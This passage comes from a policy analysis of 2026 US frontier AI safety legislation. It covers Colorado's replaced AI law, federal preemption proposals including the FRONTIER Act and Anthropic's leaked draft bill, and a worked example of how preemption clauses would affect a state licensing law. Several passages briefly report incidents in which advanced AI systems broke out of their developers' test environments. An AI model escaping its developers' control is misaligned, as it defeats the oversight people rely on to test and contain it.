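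The parties agreed to halt enforcement, so the court did not have to choose between these arguments. The halt made little difference to Colorado because the act was not yet in force. In May the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, a lighter law that focuses on disclosure, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes.

Colorado's leaders had wanted to get rid of the act for some time, though the lawsuit may have made the legislature move faster. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but then criticised it so strongly that he backed broad federal preemption to escape it. Legislators also faced the June 30 start date regardless of the lawsuit.

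Two months after Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one, the FTC still used the state as its main example of one that might be forcing companies to distort their models. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the landmark rules at the centre of the complaint had already been replaced. The commission objected to the replacement too, because it could still make an AI company liable for discrimination by its customers. Other states may conclude that narrowing a law does less to prevent federal objections than they hoped.

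xAI also sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and there it was less successful. In *X.AI v. Ellison* the court denied the company's request for an injunction. Such a denial does not decide whether a law is valid, but it leaves the state free to enforce the law while the case goes on.

Neither case has much bearing on laws about catastrophic risk. The federal government's argument in Colorado was about discrimination between people, and the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois do not regulate how a model treats different groups.

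### What the pressure achieved

When a court or Congress displaces a state law, it does so in a public ruling or statute. The effect of federal pressure is harder to measure, because legislators who drop a bill for fear of losing a grant don't have to say so, and counts of bills leave out those that were never introduced.

The visible evidence suggests the order did not stop the states. Levy found in June that they were regulating AI more, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Their bills had narrowed to chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and the prevention of catastrophes. Levy attributes that change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked broader bills as too hard on the industry. On December 1, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a survey by a technology trade association that found interest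 among both parties.

Illinois is a good test of whether the threat to broadband funds deterred states, because it had money at stake. It enacted its frontier safety law on July 6, while the threat was still outstanding, and in September it was the only state whose main broadband award agreement still needed a signature. New York weakened the RAISE Act in March 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had her own objections to the original text. Federal pressure may have strengthened her bargaining position with the legislature, but there is no good way to tell how much.

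The pressure may have most affected states without a frontier law. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, observed during the 2025 fight that California and New York can afford to lose broadband money, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations cannot. Republican legislators also have political reasons to avoid quarreling with a Republican president. If the order deterred anyone, it probably deterred them. That would leave frontier regulation to a few large Democratic states and make it easier to portray as a partisan project.

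As of early December 2026, no court is known to have struck down a frontier safety law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October by AEI, a conservative think tank, lists all three frontier safety laws as enacted and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Two of the three have not yet taken effect, but a developer can sue before then, as xAI did in Colorado.

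## The federal AI safety bills of 2026 and the state laws they would override

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress and one AI company produced six proposals for a federal law on frontier AI safety. Only one, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was formally introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on it after July 23, when the House sent it to two committees. The others were discussion drafts, outlines or private negotiations, so their wording could still change substantially.

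### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first proposal on June 4, two days after President Trump's order on voluntary model testing. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page discussion draft required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Each developer had to explain how it decided whether a model posed a catastrophic risk and how it protected the model's weights from theft. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

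The draft also provided for independent audits but left testing by the government voluntary. It would have established CAISI in law and tasked it with writing voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), which added that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements.

For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that laws on how people use or deploy AI would have survived, as would laws of general applicability. Trahan's office listed the state laws that would be preempted: California's law on disclosing training data, part of another California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards instead.

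American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned where development ends and deployment begins. The override depended on that line, which is hard to draw. If a state required developers, before releasing a model, to test whether it could help someone make bioweapons, a developer would say the state was regulating development, while the state would say it was regulating the release.

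Obernolte and Trahan offered the states a federal rule with penalties in exchange for giving up their own rules on development. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors credited the states with "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, rejected the exchange. He said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling and called this a "generational mistake". He also objected that states would be unable to respond to new harms from a technology that changes quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, opposed the override too, but he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which seems to leave room for preemption if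 the federal rule were strong enough.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, took a position between the sponsors and Carson. He wanted Congress to fix the draft, which he thought was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced it on July 23. They dropped the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research but kept the rules on frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

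| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Publish a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Hire a federally licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

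The spending test closes a gap in the state laws, whose revenue threshold leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a laboratory once its sales passed $50 million over three years.

The annual audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The licensed evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A company could not satisfy this law by setting lax thresholds and keeping to them, as it probably can in California.

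Safeguards count as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is permissive for very useful models. If an evaluator multiplied probability by size, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion.

Developers would choose their evaluators from organisations that the Under Secretary had licensed as independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first. The evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the fault and the developer had ignored it. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. Federal experts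 would see the evaluators' evidence, but developers would not have to let those experts test a model.

Evaluators would also be almost completely immune from lawsuits, under state and federal law, if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. This immunity would override state law even though it is not in the bill's preemption section, and it would remove one reason for evaluators to be careful.

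After each report, a developer would have 14 days to tell the evaluator what it planned to do about any recommended corrections. The evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. The bill does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some of them mandatory.

The strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would bind the developer immediately and could last 45 days. Except in an emergency, the Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require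 a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

A developer could ask the department for a hearing, but no court could lift a provisional order unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for a month and a half before a judge reviewed the evidence. This puts the FRONTIER Act on the fourth of the five steps from voluntary testing to licensing, because officials could stop a dangerous model but no model would need approval before release.

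These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, the administration could not have used export controls on Fable 5 for that reason, but it could have used them for another national security reason. Officials might well have needed one, since Anthropic described the flaws in that case as minor.

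### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Section 9 would bar any state rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. Section 9 is much narrower than the June draft, which would have barred all state laws about AI development. But it has no expiration date, while the June override would have expired after three years.

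Stricter federal duties would replace many of the state ones. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not currently require. Penalties would grow by the day, so a violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Once the federal duties were in force, the limit on state laws would do the public little harm until a state wanted to respond to a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

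There would be a gap before some of the federal duties took effect, like the one that followed the end of Vermont's food labels. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply from the day of enactment, as would the duty to publish reports on new models. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. California's framework requirement, which is already in force, would lapse in the meantime. The deadline for hiring an evaluator would come later still, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one.

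The override also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The bill would bar states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A state might still be able to require disclosure and audits for smaller models by arguing that the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so rules on smaller ones fall outside the override. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if smaller models became dangerous as training methods improved, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them.

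The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state might keep a rule that copies federal law. It could also mean obligations created after the bill passes, which would leave the three existing laws in force. The sponsors' summary shows that they did not intend the second reading, but judges who stick closely to the text might give the summary little weight.

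States would keep laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases of AI. The exception for general laws would probably preserve ordinary negligence suits against developers. The clause does not clearly cover a duty of care written specifically for AI developers, like the one in SB 1047, because such a duty is not a rule on disclosure, auditing or reporting. A developer could still argue that the duty conflicts with the federal system of evaluation. The audit category expressly includes any state requirement of approval before release.

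State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for penalties or an injunction under the federal law. If the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. This would protect developers from paying twice, but also let an administration that disliked a state's lawsuit stall it by filing a weaker one.

The narrower override won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was only partly satisfied. It objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

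### The Senate talks

By September, three senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 moratorium effort; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text. Aides and lobbyists told Reuters about the duty of care, the power to block models and the override of state laws. Stan adds that a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, and that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

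They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. That would give federal testers the access that the FRONTIER Act reserves for private evaluators. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as addressing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety, and said in September that he might schedule another.

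Negotiations like these could easily produce an access-only law with a ceiling, even though none of the three senators is reported to have asked for one. Klobuchar wanted testing, and the draft already overrode state laws. If the senators kept both but gave up the duty of care and the blocking power to win Republican votes or the President's signature, they would be left with an access-only law and a ceiling.

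### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It differed from the FRONTIER Act mainly in how the government would check models and stop them.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models and practices. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk because it also lets developers choose their evaluators, but those evaluators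 need a licence and could lose it.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet the harm thresholds in California's law. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

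Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because it is the reason for the case, but a developer's lawyers could still cite the omission.

The two bills differ most in whether a model stays on the market while the facts are uncertain. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes the model off the market before the dispute is heard, and a mistaken order costs the developer weeks of sales. Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the department wins its case, so people could die if the delay is a mistake. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the Fable 5 shutdown, but the FRONTIER Act also guards against abuse by requiring written reasons, short time limits and a hearing at which the Secretary must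 justify the order.

Both bills would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. No state law now explicitly gives officials that power, but under ordinary law a state court can order a company to stop dangerous conduct. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

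The draft also would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws displaced, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, so Buzbee's objection to ceilings applies especially strongly to this draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

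The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim, otherwise very critical, praised its provisions on security at AI companies, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research.

### Anthropic's case for narrow preemption

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply and argues with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

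Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The company thought common federal rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, but that states should keep their laws on children and whistleblowers and their common law on liability. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

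He cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules on high-risk medical devices as precedents for preemption. Neither gives the leaked draft much support, because every reactor needs a federal licence, and the Supreme Court barred lawsuits only over devices that federal officials had individually approved. If Congress follows those precedents, it should override state AI laws only when a federal agency must approve each model. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act would require that approval.

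Cimino's political argument is better. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. If those members hold the deciding votes, people who insist on a floor may end up with no federal law, leaving no official in the country with clear power to stop a dangerous model.

Cimino compared the draft's blocking power to how the government handles urgent risks from chemicals or unsafe workplaces, and said the standard should not be so high that nobody used the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that even the workplace law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He also thought the draft failed Anthropic's condition, because the draft's federal standard was not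 very strong.

Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both statements can be true only if the draft barred suspension on some grounds but not others, as the similar provision in the FRONTIER Act does.

Cimino said the draft left out some of Anthropic's newer ideas, including those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the development of frontier AI. The company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz still took the draft as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for, because a draft that a company circulates in Congress tends to become the starting point for negotiation.

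### The November proposals

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revision converts Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Trahan had not released the full text ten days later.

A floor of this kind would be simple to apply to deadlines. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would replace California's 15 days, and another state could still require a report within 48 hours. The floor would be harder to apply to rules that differ in kind. For example, a state might require developers to publish an evaluator's full report, while federal law required more frequent evaluations but allowed more redactions. If the final text does not say who decides which rule is more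 protective, and whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, judges will have to settle those questions.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a broad safety measure with support from both parties. An outline has no operative clauses, so it is too early to rank this bill against the others.

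The most visible of several changes since June was a run of incidents in which AI systems got out of their developers' control. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of its sponsors, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. By October, Hashim was arguing that the summer's incidents, along with warnings from AI companies' employees, had made stronger federal bills possible and stronger state laws imminent. Mowshowitz thought people who wanted lower risk thresholds had gained bargaining power, partly because they could now point to real cases.

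The elections probably explain the floor, since incidents alone could equally have led to a stricter ceiling, as they did in July. Democrats won the House in November, so Trahan no longer needed to offer as much preemption to pass a bill there. She had also been under pressure at home, where Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. This explanation rests more on timing than on anything the sponsors have said, but the incentives are clear enough.

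### The new Congress

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its two-year term ends in early January 2027. Trahan and Obernolte would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and Democrats will control the two House committees that consider it. Trahan already sits on the more important one, Energy and Commerce.

To become law, a federal floor would need a House majority, 60 votes in the Senate, and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and might veto a bill that adds federal duties and leaves stricter state laws in place. Supporters of a floor would then have to choose between accepting some preemption and waiting, and state laws would stay in force while they waited.

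The technology industry also has to decide what kind of federal law it wants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the group would accept a federal floor, since companies might be left with today's mixture of state laws. A floor would indeed give companies little relief from stricter state rules, but delaying a federal law also hurts them because states keep legislating. In May, the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

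### How near the proposals come to an access-only ceiling

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or audit duty | Audits; federal testing stays voluntary | Yearly audits; evaluations at least every six months for the largest developers | Testing with government experts, if Klobuchar prevails | Outside evaluations |
| Evaluator | Independent organisations | Developer chooses one with a federal licence | In dispute | Developer chooses one that certifies itself |
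| Power over a dangerous model | Penalties up to $1 million a day | Commerce can suspend it before a court reviews the order | Government can block some models, subject to court challenge | Commerce must persuade a court first |
| State rules overridden | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting; only the less protective rules in the November version | State AI laws, wording unpublished | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reporting and suspension of models |
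| Main exceptions | Deployment rules; general laws | Deployment rules; general laws; children; state purchases | Unpublished | Children; civil rights; whistleblowers; liability |
| Sunset | Three years | None in the July text | Unpublished | None reported |
| Role for states in enforcement | Attorneys general can enforce federal rules | Attorneys general can opt in, but federal suits take priority | Unpublished | State courts could not suspend a model for catastrophic risk |

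Anthropic's draft comes nearest to an access-only law with a ceiling on state requirements. It would let evaluators inspect models and report their findings, but officials could act on a report only by winning a difficult court case, and no agency could tighten the rules later. It is still stronger than an access-only law because a court could block a model and developers would have reporting duties. The June draft had a broader ceiling and no compulsory federal testing, but its override of state laws would have expired after three years.

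## What an access-only law would do to a state licence: a worked example

No state requires a licence for frontier models, and none of the 2026 federal proposals is purely an access-only law. This example therefore invents one of each and tests the federal law with five different preemption clauses. The results are predictions, because the law is not settled.

### The two invented laws

Call the invented state law the Certification Act. It has four parts.

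1. A developer may not release a frontier model in the state until the state's AI office has certified that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low.
2. A frontier developer owes a duty of care. It must take reasonable steps, when it trains, tests and sells a model, to prevent foreseeable mass harm.
3. A developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours, even if the incident happened during internal testing.
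4. Anyone harmed because a developer broke these rules can sue it for damages.

This example uses an invented federal law, the Access Act. It requires a developer to let CAISI test each frontier model for 30 days before release, and a developer that refuses pays a fine. CAISI reports its findings to the developer and the Secretary of Commerce. It cannot block or delay a release or require safeguards, and the Act does not require incident reports.

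### No preemption clause, or a clause that saves stricter state law

If Congress wrote no preemption clause, all four parts of the Certification Act would probably survive. A developer could obey both laws by giving CAISI its 30 days of access and obtaining the state's certificate. As in *Lohr* and *Sprietsma*, there would be no federal safety decision for the state to contradict.

The certificate is the part most at risk. A developer would argue that a state delay frustrates the federal timetable. That argument is weak if the 30 days only give testers the time they need, but much stronger if the statute says a developer "may release" its model when the 30 days end. The developer could also argue under the dormant Commerce Clause that one state's delay burdens customers everywhere else. The other parts are at less risk. An incident report might describe a weakness that CAISI had classified.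 A developer sued for carelessness would offer a clean CAISI report as evidence that it took care, which a jury could weigh without treating it as a complete defence.

The Washington Legal Foundation has made the broader claim that a bill for federal agencies to develop voluntary best practices for AI would let them occupy the whole field and displace state AI laws by implication. The Access Act seems unlikely to have that effect, since it would give CAISI nothing like the licensing power behind the nuclear rulings.

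A clause preserving stricter state laws would make all four parts easier to defend against preemption. Congress can permit state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, so a clear enough clause would also protect the certificate from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

The main doubt is what "stricter" means. A state rule giving testers 60 days is plainly stricter than a federal rule giving them 30, but a licence is a different kind of rule, so a developer could argue that the clause saves only stricter testing rules. Drafters can avoid the dispute by naming what they want to save: licences, duties of care, incident reports and suits for damages. After *Gade*, they should also avoid making that protection depend on CAISI's approval.

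### A clause on model development

Suppose the Access Act used the preemption clause from the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. It did not preempt state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay defending the draft, treats this exception as central.

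The certificate requirement could be classed as regulating either development or deployment. The state would argue that it regulates deployment because it governs release. The developer would answer that the requirement also reaches development, since getting a certificate means testing the model beforehand and fixing whatever worries the state, and the definition of development covers the decision that a model is safe enough to deploy.

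The developer would probably win, largely because of the Supreme Court's decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). After an undercover video showed workers kicking and dragging sick cows, California required slaughterhouses to kill any animal that could not walk and banned the sale of its meat. Federal law let a slaughterhouse keep a pig that could not walk and, if it passed inspection, sell the meat. The federal statute barred states from adding requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations". Those did not usually include sales, so defenders of the sales ban argued that it applied only after the regulated work had finished.

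The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to handle pigs as California wanted. Otherwise, they reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it. A ban on releasing models whose safeguards do not satisfy the state works in much the same way.

Bullock relies on that ruling to predict that courts would look at what a state law does in practice, not how it is labelled. He admits some uncertainty, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that he confuses AI models with the far larger number of products built on them, and calls it doubtful that a rule on products "specifically" regulates models just because it leads someone to retrain one. That is a good defence of a chatbot law,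 but it does little to protect the Certification Act, which applies to frontier models by name.

The state could try to distinguish the slaughterhouse case. The Supreme Court took no position on state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which it said work "at a remove" because the horses never reach the slaughterhouse. A state that banned a whole use of AI, such as letting any model control a power station, might compare its law to those bans. The comparison fails for a certificate, because state officials would examine each finished model and require its developer to fix what they objected to.

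The state would do better to argue that a developer can earn the certificate without retraining its model, for example by filtering outputs, checking customers' identities or limiting who gets access. Whether this is true depends on the technology, and each side of the preemption debate has taken a position that would help the other side here. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which opposes preemption, says in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that all core safety work happens during development. If so, a release condition is in effect a rule on development, and the developer wins. The essay defending the draft says that companies can meet most safety rules with filters and product design, which helps the state.

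The essay is more accurate about models that a company runs on its own servers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected users with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so developers can evidently add a good deal of protection at release. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove any filter around it, and only changes made in training might last. The same certificate could therefore count as a rule on deployment for one model and a rule on development for another.

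Congress could settle whether a state may require the certificate with a few words in the law. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets states regulate businesses that deploy AI only if the states put no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The word "release" would rule out the certificate. Congress could allow it by adding a sentence saying that conditions on release do not regulate development.

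The other three parts would probably survive only in part.

The duty of care could no longer cover training or testing a model, but it could probably still cover choosing customers, monitoring use and withdrawing a model that proved dangerous. A court might struggle to apply the remaining duty, because if a model helped someone make a weapon, the developer's mistake might have been a choice of training data, a missing filter or both.

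A state could probably still require an incident report when a released model caused trouble, but not when an unreleased model escaped from a test. This would be a serious loss, because some of the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 began in test environments. A court might let states require even less, because the June draft's sponsors expected the state frontier laws to be "federalized", according to Roll Call.

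The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it. If Congress put that definition into a development clause, a state could not regulate a model that a company used only internally, no matter how powerful the model was or how long the company used it.

The right to sue would survive best, provided Congress kept the June draft's exceptions. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the override exempted common law remedies. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but could not use the Certification Act's new right to sue over careless training.

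### A bar on all state regulation of frontier AI risk

If the Access Act barred every state law or requirement "regulating catastrophic risk from frontier models", it would preempt the certificate, the duty of care and the incident reports on the day it took effect, and it would replace none of them.

The state might re-enact the certificate for another stated purpose, such as preventing fraud or protecting its electricity supply. That approach worked for California's nuclear ban but not for Illinois in *Gade*, and a state office that examined models for weapons risks would look like a safety regulator whatever purpose the state gave. The state could also replace its duty of care with one covering every seller of dangerous software. A court would then have to decide whether the new law was truly general.

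Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found no cases that do much to clarify what “generally applicable” would mean for AI. The phrase clearly excludes a law that singles out AI developers. It might or might not include a law that never mentions AI but was written because of it, or an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock expects courts to disagree.

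The largest uncertainty under this clause is whether ordinary negligence suits would survive. The right to sue created by the Certification Act would be preempted along with the rest of the act, but a negligence claim rests on older law that applies to everyone. After *Durnell*, the claim's survival could depend on whether the clause barred state "requirements" or only "laws or regulations". Congress can remove the doubt by expressly preserving damages claims. Otherwise, the first people harmed by a dangerous model might spend years finding out whether they can sue.

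### A bar that waits for a federal safety standard

The last version contains the same broad bar, but the bar takes effect only when a federal safety standard for frontier models is in force. The whole Certification Act would remain in force on the day the Access Act passed. The Access Act gives no agency the power to set a safety standard, so the bar might not take effect until Congress passed another law. Delaying the bar would prevent the kind of gap that followed the override of Vermont's food labels, and it would give companies that want uniform rules a reason to lobby for a federal standard.

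The main doubt is what counts as a standard. If the clause said only "a federal safety standard", a Commerce Secretary who disliked state regulation could publish a voluntary standard, like those the June draft asked CAISI to write, and declare that the bar on state rules had taken effect. The clause should therefore require a standard that developers must obey and an agency can enforce, and the bar should lapse if a court strikes the standard down.

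Drafters would also have to decide how much state law to preempt once the federal standard exists. A federal limit on bioweapons assistance would be a reason to preempt a state certificate covering the same danger, but not state incident-reporting requirements or suits for damages.

| Preemption clause in the Access Act | State certificate | Duty of care | 72-hour incident reports | Right to sue | Main doubt |
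|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Whether a state delay frustrates the federal timetable |
| Saves stricter state law | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Whether a licence is a "stricter" form of an access rule |
| Bars laws specifically regulating model development | Probably falls | Survives for release and afterwards | Survive for released models | Negligence claims survive; the new right falls for careless training | Whether a condition on release regulates development |
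| Bars all state regulation of frontier AI risk | Falls | Falls | Fall | New right falls; negligence claims uncertain | Whether a damages award counts as regulation |
| Same bar, once a federal safety standard is in force | Survives until then | Survives until then | Survive until then | Survives until then | What counts as a federal safety standard |

### What a state could still do under a ceiling

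Even supporters of broad preemption usually leave states some powers. The White House framework of March 2026 would have left them powers over consumer protection, fraud, child safety and procurement, according to *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*. States could use three of the remaining powers to achieve some of what a licence does.

A state could refuse to buy an uncertified model for its own agencies, schools and hospitals, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. If federal law did not expressly allow this, the state would have to show that it was acting as a customer. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that denied state contracts to repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. A state also could not avoid a federal ceiling by telling private companies what to buy. In the slaughterhouse case,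 the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that preemption would make no sense if states could regulate the purchase of a product instead of its manufacture.

Purchasing rules would protect the state's own operations but would rarely delay a release. Suppose a new model is expected to earn $1 billion a month, 1% of it from the state's agencies, and the state needs a month to review it. The developer would sell to everyone else during the review and lose $10 million, rather than hold back the whole release and lose $1 billion. A purchasing condition becomes more powerful if many states adopt the same one, or if private buyers and insurers copy it.

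General consumer and liability law reaches much further, because it covers sales to everyone in the state. The attorney general could sue a developer that lied about its safeguards, and injured people could sue for negligence. The prospect of damages gives a developer a reason to be careful before release, but damages deter only up to what the company can pay. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, its victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. A licence is meant for cases where compensation afterwards is inadequate or nobody is left to claim it. A court could order a developer to stop before any harm occurred, but the state would have to discover the danger and prove it. Under a licence, the developer has to satisfy the state.

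Plaintiffs would also have trouble getting evidence. ARI points out that a developer's training records are often the only way to work out what went wrong, and that only the developer has them. The Access Act could help, because a CAISI report showing that testers had warned the developer would be strong evidence of negligence if the plaintiff could obtain it and use it in court. The FRONTIER Act would exempt evaluators' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests, though a court might still order the developer to hand over its copy. If Congress kept ordinary liability and let courts see the test results, an access-only law would put more pressure on developers than one would expect from its text.

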